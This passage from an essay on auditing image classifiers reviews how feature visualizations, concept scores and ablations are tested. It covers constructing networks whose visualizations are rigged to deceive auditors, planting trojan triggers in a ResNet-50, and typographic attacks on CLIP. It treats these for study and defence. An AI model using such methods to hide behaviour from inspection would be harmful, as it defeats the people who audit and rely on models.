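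Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested that claim directly. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, covering a different part of each with a square of average colour. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more, which requires some idea of which parts of the picture affect the unit.

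People were right 68% of the time with feature visualizations, 66% to 67% with photographs or other reference images, and 60% with none. Visualizations therefore improved accuracy by 8 percentage points, but had no significant advantage over photographs. Simply choosing the copy where the main object remained visible was right about 63% of the time. The two researchers who designed the experiment did only slightly better than the other participants, so lack of effort or understanding probably does not explain the low scores. However, a fixed square is a crude way to remove a feature, and a more precise change to the image might reveal a benefit that this test missed.

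Gale and colleagues tested whether people could name an object in the optimized images. At least 80% of viewers saw a common object for only 4.3% of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, compared with 59.3% of its output units. The instructions told people to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a unit that clearly detected stripes would have counted against the method. The result is therefore better evidence that few hidden units produce images of recognisable objects than that few are understandable.

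#### Larger models and harder questions

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* compared nine networks using the same prediction test, with about 84 randomly chosen units from each network and more than 130,000 responses. People shown photographs as references were right about 80% of the time for every network. No network was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, the oldest, and two newer designs were harder. Training a ResNet-50 to resist small adversarial changes made its feature visualizations more helpful, but photographs were still better.

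The 80% figure depends on easy questions, where one test image comes from the very top of the unit's range and the other from the very bottom. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme images. At the 99th percentile, accuracy fell sharply with photographs and came close to chance with feature visualizations. The units that were easiest in the first test were not reliably easy in the repeat. The distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered smoothly, so there was no sign that the less extreme images belonged to a separate kind of response.

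The easy version of the test may also overstate how well people understand a unit. Someone who believes that a dog unit responds to animals in general will still correctly choose a dog over a car. Oikarinen and colleagues group this experiment with a type of score that fails their extra-labels check for much the same reason.

Testing every unit in GoogLeNet this way would cost about $25,000, which limits how far such experiments can go. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) replaces the participants with a program that compares each test image with the nine photographs that activate a unit most strongly and uses the closest match. The program uses photographs because participants in the human studies had consistently done worse with feature visualizations.

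### How a feature visualization can mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose feature visualizations have nothing to do with how their units respond to photographs. Their first method relies on the fact that a program can easily distinguish an optimized image from a photograph. They start with an existing unit *F* that responds to feathers and another, *D*, that responds to donuts. A small added classifier *E* gives 1 for photographs and 0 for optimized images. With a large constant *k*, a simple version of the circuit is

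*B* = ReLU(*D* − *kE*),

*C* = ReLU(*F* − *k*(1 − *E*)),

*A* = *B* + *C*.

Let *k* be 1,000. For a photograph of feathers with *F* = 50, *D* = 0 and *E* = 1, *B* is 0 and *C* is 50, so *A* responds to the feathers. For an optimized image, *E* and *C* are both 0 and *A* equals *D*, so the optimization produces an image of a donut. The researchers did this for the whole last layer of InceptionV1, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different method, they gave all 512 units in one ResNet-50 layer nearly identical visualizations without any loss of accuracy.

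This is a serious concern for an auditor who receives a network from someone else. But it does not show that ordinary training produces such circuits, so Geirhos and colleagues looked for a similar mismatch in an unmodified InceptionV1. In every layer before the output, they compared the pattern of units activated by visualizations of the class outputs with the pattern activated by photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

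The visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, where a visualization of "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as to photographs of airplanes or pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. The researchers accept that an optimized image might have unusual low-level features, but they expected more similarity in the middle layers, which respond to object parts.

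This is good evidence that class visualizations reach a high score by an unusual route. It is less informative about neurons in early layers, such as the curve detectors, because the test covered only the network's final outputs. Far fewer layers separate a curve detector from the pixels, so there are fewer alternative routes.

Geirhos and colleagues also argue mathematically that we can infer little about a function's values elsewhere from the location of its maximum, which is all that feature visualization looks for. Two units could both reach 100 on the same optimized image, while one gives 90 for every furry animal and the other gives 0. If someone knows only the highest and lowest points of an arbitrary function, the best guaranteed prediction for a new image is halfway between the two values. They prove that this holds for neural networks in general, and that even knowing the function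 is monotonic does not help.

These worst-case results rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show that typical visualizations are wrong. People's 82% accuracy in the first prediction experiment suggests that real units usually behave more predictably than the proof's worst case, at least near the ends of their range. Example photographs come with no general guarantee either, and Geirhos and colleagues note that someone can manipulate those too.

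Circuit researchers had already conceded part of this in 2017, when Olah and two colleagues wrote that feature visualization "by itself" would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. Later work from the same group recommended combining it with photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repeat that advice and add that researchers should use visualizations to explore a network rather than to confirm what they think they have found.

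The curve study meets that standard because it also relies on drawings, blind labels and weights. Reading the weights would probably expose the donut circuit too, because unit *A* depends on two units with enormous weights from a classifier that a feather detector would not need. The catalogue of InceptionV1's early layers is more vulnerable to error, because some neurons got only a few minutes' attention and a mistaken first impression of them could easily have survived.

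## Whether the network relies on the concepts that have been named

A unit's label can be correct without explaining much about how the network reaches its answers. Three claims about a concept are easy to confuse. The weakest is that the concept is readable from a layer, because some unit or direction tracks it. A stronger claim is that a class score is sensitive to the concept, so moving the layer's activations slightly in the concept's direction changes the score. The strongest is that the network's decision depends on the concept, so removing the concept changes the answer.

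Suppose a layer has one unit each for beds, lamps and paintings, and the later layers compute

bedroom score = 5 × min(bed, 1) + 0.1 × lamp,

while the score for "living room" is always 3. A photograph gives activations of 4 for bed, 2 for lamp and 3 for painting. The bedroom score is 5.2, so the network answers "bedroom".

| Concept | Readable from the layer? | Change in score per small step | Answer with the unit at zero |
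|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | Yes | 0 | Bedroom |
| Lamp | Yes | 0.1 | Bedroom |
| Bed | Yes | 0 | Living room |

The decision depends only on beds, but the bed term has already reached its ceiling. A slightly stronger bed signal therefore adds nothing to the score, which is sensitive only to lamps. If every bedroom picture were like this one, the TCAV score would be 1 for lamps and 0 for beds.

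Network dissection and the accuracy of the classifier behind a CAV are evidence only that a concept can be read from the network's activations. A TCAV score is evidence that the network's output is sensitive to the concept. Showing that the network depends on the concept requires an experiment that removes or changes either a unit inside the network or the concept in the picture. These two experiments can give different results, since a network that loses the unit that best detects beds might still recognise beds using other units.

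*A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) describes a variant of TCAV that uses integrated gradients, which add up the slope along a path instead of measuring it at one point. As the bed activation rises from 0 to 4, the slope is 5 until the activation reaches 1, then 0. The total is 5, the bed's full contribution to the score.

### The dispute over selective units

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than other units. They studied a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. For each unit, they used the class with the highest mean activation to calculate the selectivity index that Gale and colleagues later criticised. They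 then set the unit to zero and measured how much worse the network performed.

Selectivity was a poor predictor of the damage. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095 in the digit network. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so less selective units tended to matter more, but most of this effect came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. The results were similar with mutual information, which also takes into account a unit's information about several classes.

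Morcos and colleagues concluded that explaining networks through their most selective units may be misleading. But they pointed out that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features, which limits what their result can show about network dissection. A unit that detected beds perfectly might fire in bedrooms, hotel rooms and youth hostels, and so have only moderate class selectivity.

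#### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) that overall accuracy hides most of the damage from removing a unit. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on one class by 50 percentage points and leaves the other 364 classes unchanged, overall accuracy falls by only 50/365 ≈ 0.14 points.

In an AlexNet trained on Places365, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. More than half of the units in the fifth convolutional layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed. A few classes improved slightly when a unit was removed, which also makes the drop in overall accuracy smaller.

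The largest drop in accuracy among 365 classes will look large partly because it was selected for being the largest. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions from a rotated version of the layer. Removing a random direction hurt its worst-hit class less than removing a single unit did, so selection alone doesn't explain the effect. Removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference.

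The two studies are compatible. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selective units matter little to overall accuracy, but also found that a unit's selectivity predicts the largest accuracy loss for any single class. The unit's best IoU with a labelled concept predicted this loss too, but less strongly. So did the total size of its weights, which can be measured without any concepts.

Better evidence for the labels comes from using them to predict which class loses accuracy when a unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to do this from a unit's IoU with every concept in Broden. It was right 38.7% of the time on units from two networks it had not seen, compared with about 0.3% for picking one of the 365 classes at random. Some of this success may come from Broden's scene labels, since the bedroom class is an obvious guess for a unit that matches "bedroom" scenes. Even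 so, the labels evidently carry information about what a unit is for.

#### Networks trained without selective units

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, objected that removing single units is a flawed test. If a network has two snow units and either is enough on its own, removing one changes nothing, even though the network needs to detect snow. The test also applies only to a network whose training relied on having that unit, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place.

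They therefore changed the training itself. Networks normally learn by minimizing a measure of error, and Leavitt and Morcos used

loss = error − *α* × (average class selectivity),

so that a negative *α* penalizes selective units and a positive one rewards them. With a penalty, the accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet on Tiny ImageNet rose by more than 2%. A 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2% when its average selectivity fell by a factor of about 20. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network. Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the penalty had merely moved the selectivity from single units to combinations of them, and found that it had mostly suppressed it.

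This is strong evidence that a network can classify pictures without class-selective units. But an ordinary network may still rely on the ones it has, even if it could have learned to classify without them.

### Removing units from a scene classifier

In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues applied the same kind of test to the VGG-16 scene classifier. For each class, they ranked the 512 units of conv5_3 by how much accuracy fell when each was set to zero, with no retraining afterwards. The four most important units for "ski resort" had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree. They then removed whole groups of units:

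| Units left in conv5_3 | Accuracy for "ski resort" against all other classes (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | Not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other classes follow the same pattern. Removing the 20 units most important to a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, close to chance. Removing the other 492 units instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points on average. The researchers ranked the units using training photographs and measured these effects on different photographs, so overfitting doesn't explain the pattern.

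Bau and colleagues concluded that the object detectors break scene recognition into simpler problems. The experiment supports part of this conclusion by showing that a small group of units carries most of the layer's information about a class. But the researchers chose those units by how much damage removing them caused, not by their labels, so the same 20 units would have been chosen, and the numbers in the table would be the same, even if every label in the layer were wrong.

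The labels therefore explain the result only to the extent that a unit's importance correlates with its IoU. The two are somewhat correlated, since units that ranked among the top four for many classes tended to have a higher IoU than units that were important to one class or none. But this doesn't show that a unit's label suits the classes it is important to. The four ski-resort labels do suit the class, and it would be surprising to get them by luck in a layer that also detects beds and airplanes, although "tree" and "house" would suit many outdoor scenes.

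A firmer test would first use the labels to select the snow units by IoU, then predict which classes the network would recognize less well without them, and compare the damage with that from removing other units with equally large weights. Bau and colleagues did roughly the first half of this in a generator that produces pictures of churches. They set the 20 units with the highest IoU for "tree" to zero. Over 10,000 generated pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, as the label predicted, while buildings stayed much the same. But a generator's units help to draw trees instead of detecting them, so the result doesn't carry over directly to classifiers.

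### What setting a unit to zero does

Ablation can also do damage unrelated to lost information. Suppose a unit's activation always lies between 8 and 12, and a later layer uses it only through the term (activation − 10), which therefore varies between −2 and 2. Setting the unit to zero makes the term −10, a value the later layers have never received. Setting the unit to 10 removes the same information but makes the term zero, which is within its normal range.

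Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information *deletion* and the effect of a misleading replacement *spoofing*. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's output with the constant that harms the network's performance least. They tested this on the language model GPT-2-small, which had to supply the right name in a sentence. For the median component, the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zero and 33.0% as much as the component's mean, so most of the damage measured by zeroing was spoofing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), also on language models, likewise calls zero an arbitrary value and repeats its main experiments using means.

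In image classifiers that use ReLUs, fixing units at zero is probably better than fixing them at their mean, because many of the units are zero most of the time. Morcos and colleagues found that using the mean did more damage than using zero in the CIFAR-10 network, probably because a unit's mean can be a value it never takes. For example, a unit that is 0 on nine images out of ten and 10 on the other has a mean of 1.

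When 20 units are zeroed together on a picture of a ski slope, the remaining units might still respond to snow while the main snow detectors output zero, a combination that would rarely, if ever, have occurred during training. Some of the fall to 53.5% could therefore be spoofing. Overall accuracy barely changed, so at least the intervention didn't disrupt the network generally. The 77.7% figure is less open to this doubt, because abnormal activations from zeroing 492 units would be more likely to lower it than to raise it.

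### Concepts that occur together

When two concepts occur together, as "red" and "triangle" did in the Elements dataset, their CAVs overlap. This can give a high TCAV score to a concept that has no effect on the network's output. For example, a network might classify pictures of a single bar as vertical or horizontal. In one layer, one unit is 1 for vertical bars and 0 for horizontal ones, and another is 1 for green bars and 0 for red ones. The network ignores colour, and its output for "vertical" is twice the first unit's activation.

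Now suppose 90% of green bars are vertical and only 10% of red bars are. The average activations are (0.9, 1) for green and (0.1, 0) for red. Their difference, (0.8, 1), gives the direction of a pattern-based CAV for "green". The gradient of the score is (2, 0) for every image, and

(2, 0) · (0.8, 1) = 1.6.

Scaling the CAV to length 1 changes the size of the sensitivity but not its sign. Every image has a positive sensitivity, so the TCAV score is 1. Yet repainting a bar changes only the second unit, which has no effect on the class score. If half the bars of each colour in the example pictures had been vertical, the CAV would be (0, 1) and the sensitivity would be zero. Balancing the examples in this way works only for overlaps the user has noticed.

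In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained a network on pictures of bars, where 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars were red. With enough training pictures, the network learned to ignore colour. Its answers stayed the same when they recoloured the bars, yet the TCAV score for colour was 1.0.

#### Changing the concept in the picture

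Their alternative is to change the concept in the image and run the network again. For a concept *C* and a classifier output *f*, they define the Causal Concept Effect as

CaCE = E[*f*(image) | do(*C* = 1)] − E[*f*(image) | do(*C* = 0)],

where E means the average over images. The word "do" means that someone sets the concept while leaving everything else alone, which is different from selecting pictures that already have it. If the average probability of "vertical" is 0.7 when every bar is green and 0.6 when every bar is red, the effect of green is 0.1.

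Goyal and colleagues could calculate the exact effect for bars and for scenes into which they had pasted an object. They trained networks on these scenes to tell bathrooms from showers.

| Concept, and the two classes | Share of each class with the concept | Exact effect | Estimate from generated pictures | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (horizontal, vertical) | 60%, 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
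| Red (horizontal, vertical) | 99%, 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| Red (horizontal, vertical) | 99%, 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Object (bathroom, shower) | 60%, 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Object (bathroom, shower) | 99%, 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| Object (bathroom, shower) | 99%, 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Goyal and colleagues' claim that TCAV overestimates the importance of these concepts is a little unfair, because a TCAV score is based on a count of images, not the size of the effect. The problem for TCAV is the first row, where colour has no effect but still scores 0.76.

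Nobody can calculate the exact effect for ordinary photographs, so Goyal and colleagues estimate it with a generative model. They train the model to produce pictures from a concept label and a code for everything else, then change the label and keep the code fixed. But the model learns from the same kind of data as the network and can pick up the same associations. If cars and bicycles usually appear together, it may also add a car when the label is changed to include a bicycle.

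They suggest two checks. The effect of the class itself should be large, and the effect of a meaningless random label should be close to zero. On coloured digits, the estimated effect was 0.152 for the class, where they expected at most about 0.2, and 0.003 for the random label. They acknowledge that passing both checks doesn't prove an estimate right. Their test on real portraits is weaker, because they could compare the estimated effect of blonde hair only with an estimate from another generator.

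CaCE also does not examine the inside of the network. It can show that an answer depends on snow in the picture, but not that it depends on the unit labeled "snow". The two kinds of experiment are therefore most useful together.

### Later causal tests

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, deal with concepts that affect one another. Making a person in a portrait older, for example, should perhaps also turn their hair grey. Their method includes a causal model of the concepts, so that changing one also changes whatever follows from it. They then calculate the *probability of sufficiency*, which is the probability that adding a concept would make the classifier give a particular answer, among pictures that have neither the concept nor that answer. If adding glasses to 100 such portraits produced that answer for 30, the probability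 would be 0.3. Bjøru and colleagues tried this on classifiers of celebrity portraits. The accuracy of the result depends on the causal model, which someone has to choose.

Editing pictures can also test a label. *LINE* (2026) uses an image generator to remove only the object that a unit's label names. When the volcano or the steam train was removed, the activations of the matching units in a 50-layer ResNet fell to almost zero. This is better evidence for a label than the images that activate a unit most, though these are only two examples and the generator sometimes fails or leaves artefacts. The test shows what the units respond to, but not whether any decision depends on them. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) also switches concepts on and off in pictures, but its classifier is part of the generator, so the method can't test an already trained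 network.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) examines what units contribute to an answer instead of how active they are. In a simple case, a unit with an activation of 6 and a slope of −0.5 contributes 6 × −0.5 = −3, so a very active unit can count against the class. Network dissection would give that unit the same description if the slope were positive.

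One study calculated channels' contributions in a 50-layer ResNet for 50,000 ImageNet photographs and used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of channels that act together. For each class, it removed the leading channels from the group that best tracked that class. Removing 2% of the channels for black widow spiders greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across the 1,000 classes, fewer removals were needed when the groups were based on contributions than when they were based on activations. A unit's activation is evidently an incomplete guide to its role, even when its label is right.

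### What the weights add

Bau and colleagues learned from an ablation that ski-resort accuracy depends on certain units, but not whether the snow unit raises the ski-resort score or lowers the score of a rival class such as "beach". An investigator can learn this from the weights and use them to predict the result of an edit. The dog-head circuit yielded such a prediction about right-facing animals, which neither a dissection label nor a TCAV score would have supplied.

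Such predictions usually rest on the largest weights, but the small ones can matter together. A high-low frequency detector has 1,728 weights. Suppose 28 of them are 0.5, the other 1,700 are 0.01 in size, and every input has an activation of 1. The large weights contribute 14. If the small ones have random signs, they largely cancel and typically contribute about 0.01 × √1,700 ≈ 0.4, which is safe to ignore. If they all have the same sign, they contribute 17, more than the large weights. A diagram that shows only the 28 large weights looks the same in both cases.

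*NeurFlow* (2025) hypothesizes that only a few neurons in the preceding layer strongly influence any given neuron. It tests this by knocking out those few and checking whether the images that most excite the later neuron change. If they do, the selected neurons are necessary. Showing that they are also sufficient would require removing all the others, as Bau and colleagues did when they kept only 20 units. The hand-written curve detectors left out the many small weights, so they come close to such a test for curves, which they passed only in part.

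## Finding faults that nobody thought to look for

An auditor of a trained network wants to know whether it relies on something it shouldn't, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. Researchers call such a tag a spurious signal because it predicts the right answer in the training pictures but has nothing to do with the task. Accuracy on test pictures may not reveal this reliance, since the test pictures often come from the same hospitals and carry the same tags.

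TCAV can confirm that a network relies on tags, but the auditor has to suspect tags first. Even in the retinopathy case, the unexpected score was for one of the signs that the researchers had chosen to test. Someone who studies neurons without a list of concepts can find a fault that nobody had imagined, but may run out of time before reaching it. If five of a layer's 2,048 neurons respond to the tag and the auditor can study 100 chosen at random, the chance that those 100 include at least one of the five is about 22%. The auditor would still have to recognise what the neuron detects and find out whether it matters.

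Network dissection falls somewhere in between. Nobody has to suspect a particular unit, but the vocabulary has to include hospital tags.

### Planted signals

Real faults make poor tests of a method because nobody knows how many a network has. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) therefore planted known faults in networks trained to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis and recognise ten dog breeds. In each case, the researchers added a signal to the training pictures of one class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

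To check whether a network had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to pictures that the network had put in other classes and measured the fraction that moved to the planted class. If 180 of 200 hand X-rays moved to "pre-puberty", the score would be 0.9. They called a network faulty if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

For the hand X-rays, the ordinary TCAV concepts were six regions that radiologists inspect, such as the wrist. When the researchers also tested the planted signal as a concept, TCAV revealed the reliance on tags and stripes but not on blur. When they left the signal out, the scores for the ordinary concepts did not differ significantly between faulty and normal networks. The test may have missed a small difference, but an auditor who looked only at anatomy would have found no evidence of the faults.

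TCAV at least raised no false alarms about the normal networks. Saliency maps often highlighted the tag even when the network ignored it.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One group got a warning about possible spurious signals and the other did not. These are the median answers:

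| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the predictions | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty network, which supports the researchers' conclusion that TCAV helps to confirm a visible signal the user already knows about. But the warning also lowered the rating of the normal network, and the gap between the two networks was one point with or without the warning, so some of the rejection may have come from general distrust.

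ACE makes concepts from image segments without a user's list, but Adebayo and colleagues found that its segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures they tried and was ineffective for stripes and blur. Background blur affects the whole scene around an object, so cutting up the picture seems unlikely to isolate it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes a less bleak view of explanations in general. It proposes a different way to measure whether an explanation reveals an unknown signal, and argues that some kinds may. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether visualizations look different for normal and abnormally trained networks. The visualizations did differ when the behaviour was starkly abnormal, but subtler problems were hard to detect, and the visualizations often failed to identify the images that caused the abnormal behaviour.

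### Triggers that are not in the data

A method that works from photographs can only reveal how a network responds to what they show. Feature synthesis methods, such as feature visualization, avoid this limit by generating images that push the network towards a chosen output.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested such methods on a ResNet-50 into which they had implanted 12 trojans. A trojan is a planted rule that makes a particular feature, the trigger, cause a wrong answer. They planted the rules by altering or relabelling a few training pictures:

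| Kind of trigger | Example | Training pictures changed | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A strawberry on a picture of a red wolf gives "goose" | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style | A piggy bank in the style of jellybeans gives "ruler" | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Natural object | A fork anywhere in the picture gives "cicada" | About 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

The network's accuracy on clean pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary test would give little hint of the problem. The researchers first tried 16 saliency methods on pictures that contained a patch trigger. Even with the trigger in the picture, most methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector at locating the patch.

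The researchers then applied nine synthesis methods, two of them new, and showed each method's results to a separate group of 100 people, who tried to pick the trigger for each trojan from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best methods did well above that, but none reached 50% on average, and none worked in general for style triggers. Showing people the pictures from all nine methods gave the best result, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

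The researchers also compared visualizations of single neurons with visualizations of the class output. For each trojan, they doubled the activation of each neuron in the second-to-last layer and picked the ten that most increased the score for the wrong answer. Visualizations of these ten helped people less than those of the class output. The researchers suggest this is probably because several neurons detect a trigger together and many of the neurons also show irrelevant things. This is a fair warning about relying on pictures of neurons, but a circuit researcher would normally also look at photographs and weights, which nobody in this test did.

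The benchmark is easier than a real audit in some ways. The methods were given the class that the trojan affected, whereas an auditor of an ImageNet network would have to search 1,000 classes. The right answer was also listed among the eight options, which a real audit would not provide. Casper and colleagues note that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, which may make them easier to find than ordinary faults. They also caution that 12 trojans and a multiple-choice survey are a narrow basis for dismissing any method.

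A competition on the same benchmark followed. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a new record but says it is still hard to help people diagnose trojans reliably. One entry, *TextCAVs* (2024), suggests that concept vectors can do more than confirm suspicions. It makes the vectors from written words instead of example pictures, using CLIP to link the two. The method came third, and its developers used it to identify all four of the competition's secret trojans.

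When a user can specify a concept with a single word, they can test a long list of concepts written by a language model without suspecting any of them beforehand. The fault still has to be on the list, and long lists produce false alarms. If a class depends on none of 1,000 concepts, a test at the usual 5% level will still flag about 50 of them. The auditor then has to check these by some other means, such as editing pictures.

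A more recent planted-fault test used sound. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) looks for themes that recur in explanations of a classifier's answers. It clearly identified three of the four shortcuts that the classifiers had learned. For the fourth, it reported a continuous sound, but the true cue was wind. It raised no false alarms. Four cases are too few to give a reliable success rate.

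### Neurons that read

The clearest example of a fault found by studying neurons comes from CLIP. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied neurons near the end of CLIP's image network, using feature visualizations and pictures that strongly activated them. Many of the neurons responded to the same idea in several forms. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes one that responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$".

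If the same neuron responds to a thing and to its name, writing the name on something else should mislead the model. Adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog did make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. When Goh and colleagues wrote "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. These typographic attacks, as they called them, often worked with handwritten words in real photographs too.

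The team probably found this fault by both watching the model and studying its neurons. According to the paper's contribution notes, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read. He suggested the attacks after the team discovered that CLIP used text to classify images. Studying the neurons helped the team explain the fault and predict which words would cause which mistakes.

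The same survey found associations that a user might not have thought to test. A "Middle East" neuron was associated with terrorism, and another neuron fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI compared the second case to earlier photo-tagging incidents that it considers unacceptable. Finding such a neuron gives an auditor something specific to investigate, but does not show which answers the neuron affects.

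The survey also missed some things. CLIP could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, sometimes even the neighbourhood, yet the team never found a neuron for the city. They suspect the information lies in a direction or some more complicated structure. An auditor worried about a model that can locate people from their photographs could have read every neuron's description without finding this ability, but testing the model on a few photographs would have revealed it.

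Typographic attacks are still a problem. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 real photographs with misleading text. The attacks reduced accuracy by an average of 26% across 99 vision-language models, according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which tests them on household robots. Researchers have since traced much of the effect to particular attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between patches of an image. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) introduces a way to find and suppress these heads without labelled examples of attacks. Once someone had noticed the fault, researchers could study it with methods that only work on known faults.

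### Searching through descriptions

Written labels let an auditor search all of a network's units by keyword. Hernandez and colleagues tested this use of MILAN, their system for describing units, by planting a fault modelled on one in CLIP. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on ten classes, with the correct class name written in the corner of half the training pictures. In the test pictures, the written name was random and usually wrong. The network classified 58.8% of these correctly, compared with 69.9% of pictures without text.

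The researchers searched MILAN's descriptions for "text", "word" or "letter" and found 300 matches among 1,024 units. They set these units to zero one at a time, starting with those whose removal did the least harm on ordinary validation pictures. Removing 13 raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 percentage points, a little under half of the accuracy lost because of the text. Choosing units the same way from the whole network raised it by less than one point, so the descriptions helped.

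The 4.9-point gain depends on using misleading pictures to decide when to stop removing units. An auditor without such pictures would have gained 3.1 points. The researchers also knew which words to search for because they had planted the text themselves. Someone who didn't know this might still have noticed that nearly a third of the units had descriptions about writing. But a network can have text units without relying on them, and the researchers don't say how many such units a network trained on clean pictures would have.

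Their second audit did include a comparison. To protect privacy, other researchers had blurred the faces in ImageNet and trained 12 networks on the result. Hernandez and colleagues searched the unit descriptions for words such as "face" and "eyes", then inspected the matching units by hand. They found 142 units selective for faces, compared with 213 in networks trained on the original pictures, so blurring evidently reduces the number of such units by about a third but does not eliminate them. Some of the 142 seemed to respond more strongly to women's faces or Asian faces. Hernandez and colleagues had set out to look for faces in general, and they noticed these narrower preferences only when they inspected the units.

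### Starting from what the labels leave out

SemanticLens uses a list of expected concepts to decide which neurons need a closer look. The method, from *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, collects the image regions that most excite a neuron, typically 30 of them. It passes them through a model such as CLIP and averages the resulting vectors. The neuron's alignment with a list of concepts is then

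alignment = max over concepts *c* of [*s*(*c*, neuron) − *s*(empty text, neuron)],

where *s* is cosine similarity. Suppose a neuron's similarity is 0.24 to "curved horns", its best match, and 0.20 to the empty text. Its alignment is 0.04, and it gets that label. If the best match on the list were only 0.17, the alignment would be −0.03, and the neuron would go to a person for inspection. A separate calculation estimates how much each neuron contributes to an answer, so the person can begin with the unexplained neurons that matter most.

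The researchers tried this on the "ox" class of a 50-layer ResNet. Among the important neurons that matched nothing on their list, they found ones for palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which often appear in ImageNet's pictures of oxen. (The paper gives the number 179 in the same layer both to the neuron for Indian people and to one for long-furred animals on grass. Either the neuron has two meanings or one of the numbers is a misprint.)

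They then checked whether these features affect the answer, using generated pictures that contained no ox. A palm tree, a cart or an Indian person alone had little effect, and the network's "ox" scores for these pictures were easy to tell apart from its scores for real oxen. When a picture contained all three, "ox" was among the network's top five answers more than half of the time. This is a good example of an audit that finds a fault nobody suspected and then tests its effect on behaviour. It also shows that testing concepts one at a time can understate a fault.

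In all 26 further classes, the researchers found some reliance on features they considered spurious or part of the background, such as snow for "shovel". Whether this reliance is a fault depends on how the model is used. Snow is reasonable evidence for a shovel in a holiday album, but bad evidence in a system that has to find shovels indoors.

#### The melanoma case

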